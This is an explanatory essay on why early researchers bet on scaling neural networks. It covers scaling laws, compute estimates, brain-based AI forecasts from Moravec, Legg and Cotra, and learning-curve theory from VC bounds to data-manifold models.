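# The early bet on scale in deep learning: why some researchers believed that more data and compute would reliably make better models

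## What the scaling bet claims and how scaling is measured

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than rules written by a programmer. Researchers can improve a network by finding a better design, or by keeping the design and scaling up everything else. The scaling bet is the decision to invest in larger models, datasets and training runs in the belief that performance will keep improving. A few researchers made this bet while most of their field was looking for better designs, and some of them concluded that scaling would eventually produce machines more able than people. The AI industry is now built on this bet. Whether the early believers had good reasons depends on what they measured and exactly what they believed, because "scaling" covers claims of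 very different strength.

### How a network learns, and what that costs

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in those operations, and N is the number of parameters. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its web text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word.

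Training starts from random parameters. The training program feeds the network a batch of text, compares its probabilities with the tokens that came next, and uses calculus to find which way to adjust each parameter to make the right tokens more probable. It adjusts every parameter slightly and moves on to the next batch. Kaplan and colleagues usually repeated this 250,000 times, with about half a million tokens in each batch. The network gets no separate instruction in grammar or facts, and learns them only because they help it predict the next token.

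Researchers score a language model by its loss, and lower is better. The loss for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over many tokens. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and a model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. Some papers instead report perplexity, which lecture slides from UMass define as e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, which is what a model would get by giving equal probability to 20 tokens. Because a network can memorise its training text, the loss that matters is the loss on text it has not seen. Losses from different papers are rarely directly comparable, because loss depends on the text and on how researchers split it into tokens.

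The last quantity is compute, written C: the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). With D for the number of training tokens, a rule of thumb gives

C ≈ 6ND

Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Going back through the network to find the adjustments takes about four more, for a total of six. So a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

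The rule is accurate enough for most purposes. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared its estimates with a full count of operations for six models, from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimate. The rule's main omission is the computation that relates tokens to one another within a passage, which becomes significant when a model reads very long passages at once.

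C = 6ND also means that a fixed compute budget allows different combinations of model size and data. Training a model with 2 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes as much compute as training one with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, and the accepted answer changed between 2020 and 2022.

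### Power laws and irreducible loss

Suppose researchers train a series of networks that differ in one resource, x, which may be N, D or C, and plot the loss against it. Over wide ranges the points tend to lie close to a curve of this form:

L(x) = E + a·x⁻ᵇ

A fitted formula like this is a scaling law. The number a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent b sets how steeply it falls. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of x removes. The remaining term estimates how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) calls this term the reducible loss.

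The loss on text has a floor because nobody can fully predict text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay on what makes large training runs work, gives the example of a personal blog that goes on tangents and mentions the writer's private acquaintances, whose names a model couldn't guess from the rest of the internet. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a floor of 1.69 for their own text, a perplexity of about 5.4. Even a perfect predictor would on average be as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

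That estimate is less certain than it looks, because researchers infer E by fitting a curve and extending it to infinity. Henighan and colleagues could not extract a meaningful value for language from the largest models of 2020. When only one resource grows, E also includes the error caused by limits on the others. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained translation networks of fixed size on increasing amounts of data. The error followed a power law plus a constant, and they interpreted the constant as the error left when the network runs out of capacity. More data would not have removed that error, though a larger network might have.

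The power law does not hold at every dataset size. Hestness and colleagues describe a region of very small datasets where the network can do little better than guess, followed by a power-law region and then a region where irreducible error dominates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

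In a hypothetical case where b is 0.1 and E is zero, using ten times as much of the resource multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.79, a cut of about 21 percent. Halving the loss takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much. The right-hand column below starts from the same loss, but 1.5 of it is irreducible.

| Resource | Loss if E = 0 | Loss if E = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10× | 3.18 | 3.49 |
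| 100× | 2.52 | 3.08 |
| 1,000× | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| 10,000× | 1.59 | 2.50 |

With the floor included, the first tenfold increase lowers the total by only 13 percent, although each tenfold increase still cuts the reducible part by 21 percent.

### Steady progress or diminishing returns

People come away with opposite impressions of the same curve, mostly because of the axes. When E = 0, taking logarithms of the formula gives log L = log a − b·log x, which is a straight line. On a graph with logarithmic axes, every tenfold increase in x therefore lowers the point by the same distance, with no sign of slowing. In ordinary units, the gains shrink. In the middle column of the table, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.82, while the fourth lowers it by 0.41 and requires a thousand times as large an increase in x.

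Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) argues for this second reading. On the best-known graph of 2020, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 takes about a million times as much compute, and the paper calls this scaling "poor but predictable". That description is fair, and Kaplan and colleagues, who drew the graph, had themselves written that power laws mean diminishing returns. The writer Gwern Branwen noted in November 2024, in a comment under Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, that returns had diminished from the start and that the forecasts already included this. Results would count against scaling if they were worse than the curve predicted.

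Progress felt fast because compute grew exponentially. Forethought cites estimates that training compute rose about fourfold a year while better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about three, which together made effective compute grow about twelvefold a year. At an exponent of b = 0.1, that growth lowers the reducible loss by about 22 percent a year for as long as someone keeps funding it. Lu (2026) similarly argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that the practical burden of scaling depends on efficiency as well as on the exponent.

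The curve does not show whether a better model is worth its cost. Forethought attributes the early enthusiasm to how much spending could still grow, since a big company could afford even runs thousands of times larger than any before them. The value of a better model might also rise much faster than its loss falls. For example, a slight improvement might turn a model that earns nothing because it does only half of someone's job into one that earns a salary.

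### Four claims under one word

Arguments about scaling often run together four claims:

1. More resources help: a larger model with more data and compute will perform better.
2. The gain is predictable: researchers can say in advance how much better.
3. Lower loss brings useful abilities, such as translating, programming or proving theorems.
4. Scale alone leads to human or superhuman ability.

It is quite possible to accept the first two and doubt the rest.

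Controlled experiments are the best evidence that more resources help, since they vary one resource and hold the others fixed. Large models that beat all earlier ones are weaker evidence, because their builders usually change the design and the data along with the size. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, a training run benefits from scale only if it has an objective that cannot be gamed, data with ever finer structure to learn, an architecture that stays numerically stable as it grows, an optimiser that keeps lowering the loss, and the engineering to make these parts work together. If one of these fails, a bigger network may train badly. The essay gives this as the reason the field did not find scaling sooner, even though making a small model bigger is easy to try.

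The test of **predictability** is to fit a curve to small runs and record the forecast before training the large model. Fitting a curve to existing results is much weaker evidence. Learning theory predicts the curve's shape but has been a poor guide to its slope. Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review* notes that theorists often derived exponents of 1 or 1/2, while measured exponents usually fall below 1/2. The forecasts also cover less than discussions of them suggest. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* finds clear laws only for the relation between parameters, the amount of data from one fixed source, and loss on that same kind of data.

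The scaling curves don't show how lower loss translates into abilities. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether it would improve performance on real language tasks. Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) argues that it should, measuring loss in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers that to about 5, learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4, and at around 2 the sentences start to make sense. After that, the gains look tiny. A model that always picks the right pronoun for "Janelle" beats one that picks "he" or "she" at random by less than 0.02 bits, yet readers would notice the difference. On this view, the last small reductions in loss are worth the most because only reasoning and knowledge of the world can produce them.

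Some experiments support this claim. When Henighan and colleagues retrained image-generating models to classify images, classification kept improving with model size even after the loss at generating images had nearly reached its minimum. But *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* gives a good reason for caution, because a model learns its dataset, which may not match what anyone wanted it to learn. A model trained on raw web text will learn forum styles and celebrity gossip long before difficult mathematics, so its loss can keep falling while the wanted skill barely improves. Mathematics can even have a *lower* loss than casual prose, because a proof is predictable to a model that follows it. Developers respond by choosing data closer to the skills they want, which is partly why small recent models outperform huge older ones. Evidence for this claim therefore has to come from direct tests of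 ability, and comparing two famous models reveals little about the effect of scale unless they were trained on similar data.

A loss curve doesn't show what level of loss corresponds to **human ability**. Forecasts that compare computers with the brain try to estimate when computers will reach that ability, and they are relevant only to the claim that scaling can get there. The most direct evidence on that claim is the record of frontier models, the most capable of their time. Branwen's essay uses a different benchmark, people's ability to predict text, which it puts at roughly 0.7 bits per character. It argues that a model that matched people on every possible text could replace them in any job that consists of writing. Branwen called this reasoning logically impeccable but didn't find it convincing before GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. The reasoning shows that a model with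 a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but not whether any real model would reach that loss. The necessary text might not exist, or the network might keep learning surface facts forever.

### The strong and the weak scaling hypothesis

Those doubts separate two positions that Branwen's essay names. The strong scaling hypothesis holds that scale alone is enough once researchers have found an architecture that scales. They can then simply train ever larger networks, and ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. On this view, a powerful network is a larger version of a weak one, much as the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. Branwen thought that researchers had found such an architecture by 2020.

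According to the weak scaling hypothesis, general intelligence will need very large and expensive models, but important algorithms still have to be invented. Branwen, an outsider, attributed this view to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, based on how the laboratory behaved. Branwen thought DeepMind valued compute largely as a better tool for finding the right algorithms, and expected to rebuild the abilities of a mammalian brain one module at a time, each of which could scale once someone had invented it.

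Neither hypothesis predicts when a given ability will appear. Branwen knew of no one who had predicted, in numbers, that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did. The scaling bet also doesn't require the strong version, because an investor has reason enough to fund the next model if they expect only a more useful product.

The strong and weak hypotheses are hard to tell apart because training methods change as models grow. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* observes that since GPT-3, the industry has applied the word "scaling" first to parameters and compute, then to data and its quality, and later to reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful outputs) and to the length of a model's reasoning. Someone who believes the strong hypothesis can regard these changes as more scaling, while someone who believes the weak one can regard them as the inventions that were missing.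 A capable new model is consistent with both hypotheses, so the evidence that could separate them has to come from comparisons that increase scale while holding the method fixed.

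## Forecasts from brain size and computer speed

The oldest argument for scale was that intelligence requires a certain amount of computation, which can be estimated from the brain, and that the price trend of computers can be extended to predict the year when that much computation will be cheap. The argument involved no experiments on neural networks. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon, spent about 25 years refining it.

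### Moravec's calculation

In the 1970s Moravec was trying to make a computer steer a vehicle by camera, and was frustrated that it took minutes to process a single image. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations a second on million-pixel images. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to perform one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. A separate estimate, based on how often neurons can change state, also gave a gap of about a million. Moravec compared AI to early aviation, in which designers learned aerodynamics by flying bad aeroplanes with strong engines: "With enough power anything will fly." His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

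The best-known version of the calculation is in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* It begins with the retina, which neuroscientists understood fairly well and whose work robot-vision programs could imitate. The retina sends about a million fibres to the brain, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it handles about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

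1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS, for the whole brain.

Moravec checked this against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did work that would require an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

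The date comes from counting doublings. AI programs typically ran on about 500 MIPS in 1998, so they needed 200,000 times more computing power, which is between 17 and 18 doublings. That would take until about 2016 at the late 1990s pace of one doubling a year, until about 2024 at the 18 months typical of the 1980s, and until about 2033 at the older pace of two years. Moravec expected home computers to have the necessary power before 2030. A very crude brain estimate can still give a fairly stable date, because an error of a factor of ten moves the date by only three to seven years.

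His earlier forecasts had been less stable, as Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

| Time of forecast | Operations per second needed | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | About ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | About 20 years, in a supercomputer |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | About 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
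| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Before 2030, in a home computer |

Moravec's 1978 forecast of prices failed more clearly than the first two forecasts, which depended on large projects that nobody funded. He put the price of a machine slightly weaker than a PDP-10 at about $1,000 and expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper within ten years. By the figures in his 1998 paper, $1,000 in 1990 still bought only 1 MIPS, roughly the speed of a PDP-10.

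Predicting when hardware will match the brain matters only if AI improves along with hardware, and Moravec argued that it does. Robots with 1 MIPS could track a white line, and robots with 100 MIPS could follow a road. Early software for reading printed text relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters, but once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs that learned the letter shapes from examples took over. Moravec attributed the field's slow progress to a lack of computing power. Computers became far cheaper from 1960 to 1990, but AI researchers used the savings to buy more machines rather than faster ones, so the power behind a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS.

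### Which number, and which algorithm?

The journal printed objections alongside the paper. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess, vision and speech, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because computer speed limited them. Those researchers worked on problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew, which faster chips might do little to overcome. Moravec replied that human intuition is mostly unconscious and needs both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got vast computing power. His evidence couldn't settle how much speed mattered, because the programs on faster machines were also newer and better designed.

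Anders Sandberg, another commentator, doubted that the retina represents the rest of the brain, because the retina is thin, flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. By counting signals between groups of cortical neurons, he got 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. In the 1980s, Moravec himself had extrapolated from the retina by number of neurons instead of volume and got a lower figure, 10⁷ MIPS. These three reasonable methods give results that differ by up to a factor of a thousand. By the doubling argument, that is 10 to 20 years of hardware progress, which is tolerable in a forecast of this kind.

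The missing algorithm is a more serious problem, because a computer as fast as a brain does nothing intelligent without the right program. In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind the following year, expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. He concluded that computing power would no longer be the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Cheap computing would help with that too, since researchers could test more candidates and use less efficient algorithms.

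Legg also thought that neuroscience was narrowing the search. The brain appeared to learn from reward much as reinforcement-learning programs did, and experts told him they would understand that system within ten years. The cortex was the hard part, but he guessed that within a decade machine-learning methods such as deep belief networks (early deep networks that learn from unlabelled data) would be powerful enough to perform its function. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk that October in which Legg predicted that some of the groups building brain-like systems would get promising results and then gain access to the largest supercomputers of the time.

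Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the mean, with a 90 percent chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. The researcher Carl Shulman objected in a comment under the post that such a narrow range needed an explanation of why other experts disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends gave similar dates, but admitted that his sample was probably biased. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he gave a 50 percent chance by 2028 and a 90 percent chance by 2050, which left much more room for a late arrival than his earlier forecast.

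Other people reached similar dates from hardware estimates. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) compared several estimates of the brain's processing power and argued that superhuman AI would come in the first third of the twenty-first century. Gwern Branwen originally dismissed this kind of forecasting as numerology, since falling chip prices do not by themselves produce algorithms, but retracted that after GPT-3. In a 2024 interview, Branwen described GPT-3 as the decisive public evidence for the world that Moravec, Legg and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted. Branwen came to believe that progress in deep learning comes from compute, data and trial and error, so cheap computing helps produce algorithms by letting researchers run more trials.

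### Biological anchors

All these forecasts estimate the computing power needed to *run* a mind, but training a neural network takes far more computation than running it for a second. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, adapted the argument to training. Her draft report on "biological anchors" estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative model, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

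Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as a central estimate for the brain, ten times Moravec's figure, and assumed that an artificial network would need about ten times as much. She then used six biological quantities as anchors to estimate how much compute training would take with the methods of 2020, and gave each anchor a weight.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain does while growing up | 5% |
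| Short-horizon network | Training a brain-sized network on tasks where feedback comes within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

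The remaining 10 percent covered the possibility that all six anchors were too low. The lifetime anchor is 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude. The three network anchors lie between these extremes. Cotra calculated them by multiplying the compute needed to run the network for a second by the length of a task and by the number of tasks the network must practise on. She extrapolated that number from the behaviour of existing networks. Each step up in horizon multiplies the total by about a thousand.

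Cotra compared these requirements with a forecast of what developers could afford. She assumed that hardware would halve in price about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1 percent of American GDP. She estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and nearly 80 percent by 2100. The median was about 2040 under assumptions she considered aggressive and about 2080 under those she considered conservative. In August 2022 she moved her median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that a model able to automate AI research would be enough, and that such a model might learn from short tasks.

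Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, criticized the whole approach in a December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly what people can.) Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but they can barely measure the second and know almost nothing about the third, and a mistake about any of them ruins the forecast. He argued that they can't estimate the computing power AGI needs from the amount the brain uses, because a machine would work so differently. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, he noted, and nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer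 with 20 watts. He added that a median forecast of 2050 fitted an old joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. He expected it sooner than 2050.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the report mainly for setting bounds. If brute-force training would work with one of the estimated amounts of compute, AI should arrive by roughly the time people can afford that much compute, and a better method would only make it arrive sooner. On this view, Yudkowsky's main objection suggested that 2050 was too late, which Yudkowsky already believed. The blogger Scott Alexander thought the anchors deserved some weight because human inventions often end up within a few orders of magnitude of their natural counterparts in efficiency. Both replies are reasonable, but they support a looser claim than a median year. An upper bound also holds only if training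 with the estimated compute would work, and the biological figures can't establish that.

### How the forecasts look in December 2026

Moravec was right about the price of speed. Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card, which cost $699 in 2020, has a peak rate of about 119 trillion low-precision operations a second, slightly above his figure of 10¹⁴, though these operations are narrower than the general instructions he was counting. But the card has only 10 gigabytes of memory, far less than the 100 terabytes he expected at a megabyte for every MIPS. The supercomputer Legg predicted arrived two years late, when the American machine Frontier passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022.

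The dates for human-level AI have held up well too. When Moravec wrote, many experienced AI researchers expected it to take centuries. In November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, although VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Legg's forecast date has not arrived yet. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now applies the 2028 date to an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and expects full AGI, which includes feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Progress has been less orderly than that, since AI systems have already helped with a famous proof, which belongs among the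 feats he associates with full AGI.

Whether Legg turns out to be right depends partly on the definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that an expert panel surveyed that spring gave a median forecast of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Such panels have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it.

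The reasoning behind the early dates explains only part of this success. Moravec and Legg were right that cheap computing would let learning replace hand-built design and that researchers with enough power would find workable algorithms, an insight many experts rejected. The brain figure contributed much less, because it referred to the power of one affordable machine, whereas the successful systems were trained on enormous clusters. Moravec had described something like this in 1998, when he imagined factory supercomputers training programs to be copied to customers' robots. But he left such training out of his calculation and assumed that nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate a person. The successful algorithms also differed from the ones they expected. Legg had looked to deep belief networks and neuroscience, while Moravec thought that more specialised designs than neural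 nets would suit robots better.

Cotra's model was better than those behind the other forecasts, but her date was less accurate because she assumed growth that was too slow. She was right to count training compute. Her assumptions imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, or tenfold in about two and a half years. The estimates that Forethought cites imply twelvefold growth a year, or tenfold every eleven months. Algorithms account for much of the difference, since they improved about threefold a year and she had expected a doubling every two or three years. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that a forecast can fail just by misjudging how fast knowledge grows. Cotra also put most of her weight on anchors that now look too high. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With five years of threefold annual improvement in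 algorithms, the same results would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP using 2020 methods, which is 100,000 times the lifetime anchor and a trillionth of the evolution anchor.

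## What learning theory predicted

Forecasts based on brain size did not address how much a network improves with more data. Mathematicians and physicists had studied that question long before anyone trained a large network. They used learning curves, which plot a learner's error on unseen cases against m, the number of training examples. By the early 1990s, their results gave good reason to expect steady improvement from more data, but also suggested that this improvement would take far less data than it did.

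### Worst-case guarantees

Suppose a learner has a list of a million candidate rules, one of them correct, and crosses out every rule that gets a training example wrong. A rule that errs on at least a fraction q of all cases survives m random examples with probability at most (1 − q)ᵐ. The chance that at least one such rule survives is at most a million times that. For q = 2 percent and m = 1,000, this upper bound is about 0.2 percent, so every rule still on the list almost certainly errs on less than 2 percent of cases.

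Counting the rules a model can express doesn't work for a neural network, whose parameters can take infinitely many values. The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the count with what is now called the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of data points that a model can label in every possible way. A straight line on a flat sheet can separate three points in all eight ways, provided they don't lie in a row, but it can't separate any set of four points in all sixteen ways, so its VC dimension is 3.

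If a model can represent the correct rule, its error is at most about v/m, where v is its VC dimension and m is the number of training examples. If it can't, its error exceeds the best it could achieve by at most about √(v/m). Both formulas omit logarithmic factors. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues point out in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* that no one can improve these bounds much without assuming something about the data.

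These guarantees are power laws with exponents of 1 and 0.5, but they are far too loose for real networks. Researchers presumed that a network's VC dimension was roughly its number of parameters. On that assumption, a network with a million parameters trained on 10,000 examples has an error bound of 100, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. Yet some networks had already learned to read handwritten digits well from considerably fewer examples than they had parameters. Taken literally, the bounds were a reason not to build large networks, since every added parameter weakens the guarantee.

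The bounds are loose partly because of how the proof counts bad rules. In the list example, it treats every bad rule as if it erred on exactly 2 percent of cases, although many might err far more often and be ruled out much sooner. The bounds also have to hold for the least favourable data possible. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, 2020) explains that they trace only the upper edge of all possible learning curves, so the curve for any one problem may fall much faster. Vapnik suggested that the bounds are also loose because the usual training method reaches only a small part of what a network could represent.

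### Typical cases

Statistical mechanics derives the behaviour of a gas from averages over its molecules. Physicists applied the same mathematics to learning, averaging over possible networks to find how a typical one would perform. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992) found in *Four Types of Learning Curves* that this performance depends on whether the training answers contain noise and on what kind of machine is learning.

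| Training answers | Machine | Error after m examples | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Deterministic, with one correct parameter setting | a/m | 1 |
| Always right | Deterministic, with a whole region of correct settings | a/m² | 2 |
| Noisy | Deterministic | a/√m | 0.5 |
| Noisy | Stochastic (its output is partly random) | c + a/m | 1, above a floor of c |

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, also derived a power law for networks whose parameters and outputs vary smoothly. Some other networks jumped from poor to perfect performance at a certain number of examples. In 1993 Amari proved in *A universal theorem on learning curves* that, for yes-or-no tasks without noise, the learner's average uncertainty about the next answer falls in proportion to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. This holds for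 any architecture, so a better design could not make the curve steeper.

A coin shows where the exponent of 0.5 comes from. Let a learner estimate a fair coin's chance of heads from the fraction of heads in m flips. A single flip has a variance of 1/4. The variances of independent flips add up, so the number of heads has a variance of m/4 and a standard deviation of √m/2. Dividing by m turns the number of heads into a fraction, and gives a typical error of

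(√m/2) / m = 1/(2√m)

The standard error in estimating a fair coin's probability of heads is 5 percentage points after 100 flips and half a point after 10,000, so a hundred times as much data makes the estimate ten times as accurate. Hestness and colleagues prove the same rate for the average absolute error, which is about 0.4/√m after m flips. The exponent depends on how researchers score the estimate. Close to the truth, the logarithmic loss that language models use grows with the square of the error, so the same coin gives an exponent of 1 instead of 1/2.

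### The Bell Labs forecast

In 1993 a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories, which included Vapnik, used learning curves to decide which classifiers to train on a large database. Training every candidate on that much data was impractical. Picking whichever did best on a small sample was risky, because a classifier that starts out ahead can fall behind as the data grow.

Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, modelled the error on the training examples as well as the error on unseen ones. A small training set is easy to fit, so training error starts low and rises, while test error starts high and falls. They assumed that both approach the same final value E at the same rate:

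test error = E + a·m⁻ᵇ
training error = E − a·m⁻ᵇ

The sum of the two is 2E, which doesn't depend on m. The difference is 2a·m⁻ᵇ, which plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. A few medium-sized runs are therefore enough to estimate E, a and b, and the formulas then give the error on the full database.

The method worked very well for simple linear classifiers that separated the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. From runs with up to 2,560 examples, Cortes and colleagues accurately predicted the curves out to 15,360. The curves for a small network with several layers followed the same straight lines. The practical test compared LeNet, an established digit-reading network, with a version that had more feature maps (banks of pattern detectors). Training the new version on all 60,000 digits would take three weeks. From three smaller runs, the group predicted that it would make less than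 half as many errors as the old one. The result of the full run agreed well with this prediction.

This was a real prediction, and it justified spending more compute on a larger network nearly three decades before language-model developers did the same. But it was a single forecast on an easy task, and it extrapolated only the amount of data, with the network's size fixed. The measured exponents lay between 0.5 and 1, as the physicists had calculated, but the group noticed that harder tasks had smaller exponents and higher final errors, which no theory of the time explained.

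### Cells on a map

In 2017, Baidu's researchers published exponents ranging from 0.07 to 0.35. Halving the reducible error takes four times as much data at the older theory's exponent of 0.5, but about 20,000 times as much at 0.07, so someone who relied on that theory would have greatly underestimated the data they needed.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) accounts for part of the gap. As the data grow, a network of fixed size eventually approaches the best performance it can reach. The error above that limit comes from chance in which examples were sampled, as with the coin, and the exponent is 1 for any dataset or architecture. When the network is large enough that its size doesn't limit it, the exponent depends on the data and is usually below 1.

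Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, had already proposed a geometric reason for the small exponents. In their account, all possible inputs form a d-dimensional space where similar inputs lie close together and the right answer varies smoothly. A network with N parameters can divide this space into about N regions and fit a simple function in each.

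1. If the cells have sides of length s, there are s⁻ᵈ of them, so s shrinks as N⁻¹ᐟᵈ.
2. Common networks fit a straight slope within each cell. The slope misses the true curve by an amount proportional to s².
3. The loss grows with the square of that miss, and so with s⁴.

Putting these together gives

reducible loss ∝ s⁴ = N⁻⁴ᐟᵈ

The exponent is 4/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data rather than the number of pixels or words. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which inputs vary after the network has discarded whatever is irrelevant to its task. Data with 8 dimensions give an exponent of 0.5, and data with 40 give 0.1. The exponent falls as d rises because halving the width of the cells takes 2ᵈ times as many parameters. Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to the amount of training data, since the distance from a new case to the nearest of m training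 examples shrinks as m⁻¹ᐟᵈ.

To test this, Sharma and Kaplan estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in a network's last layer. When they trained networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, 4 divided by the measured exponent was almost exactly equal to d. The match was also good for a standard set of small photographs, but not for language, where the exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions and they measured at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model. This doesn't strictly contradict the theory, because 4/d is only a minimum for the exponent and data with a simple structure can exceed it, but a minimum is much less useful than a prediction of the exponent itself.

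Intrinsic dimension is also hard to measure reliably. Sharma and Kaplan found their method less reliable above about 20 dimensions, and they measured a dimension of only about 7 within a single passage of text. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) reports a more basic problem. Intrinsic dimension isn't defined for modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), yet the usual estimators can still return a plausible number.

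### A long list of skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, instead model a network as acquiring many separate facts and skills, called quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. In their model, a network learns the most useful quanta first, and usefulness follows a power law in which the k-th most common quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k⁻⁽¹⁺ᵇ⁾.

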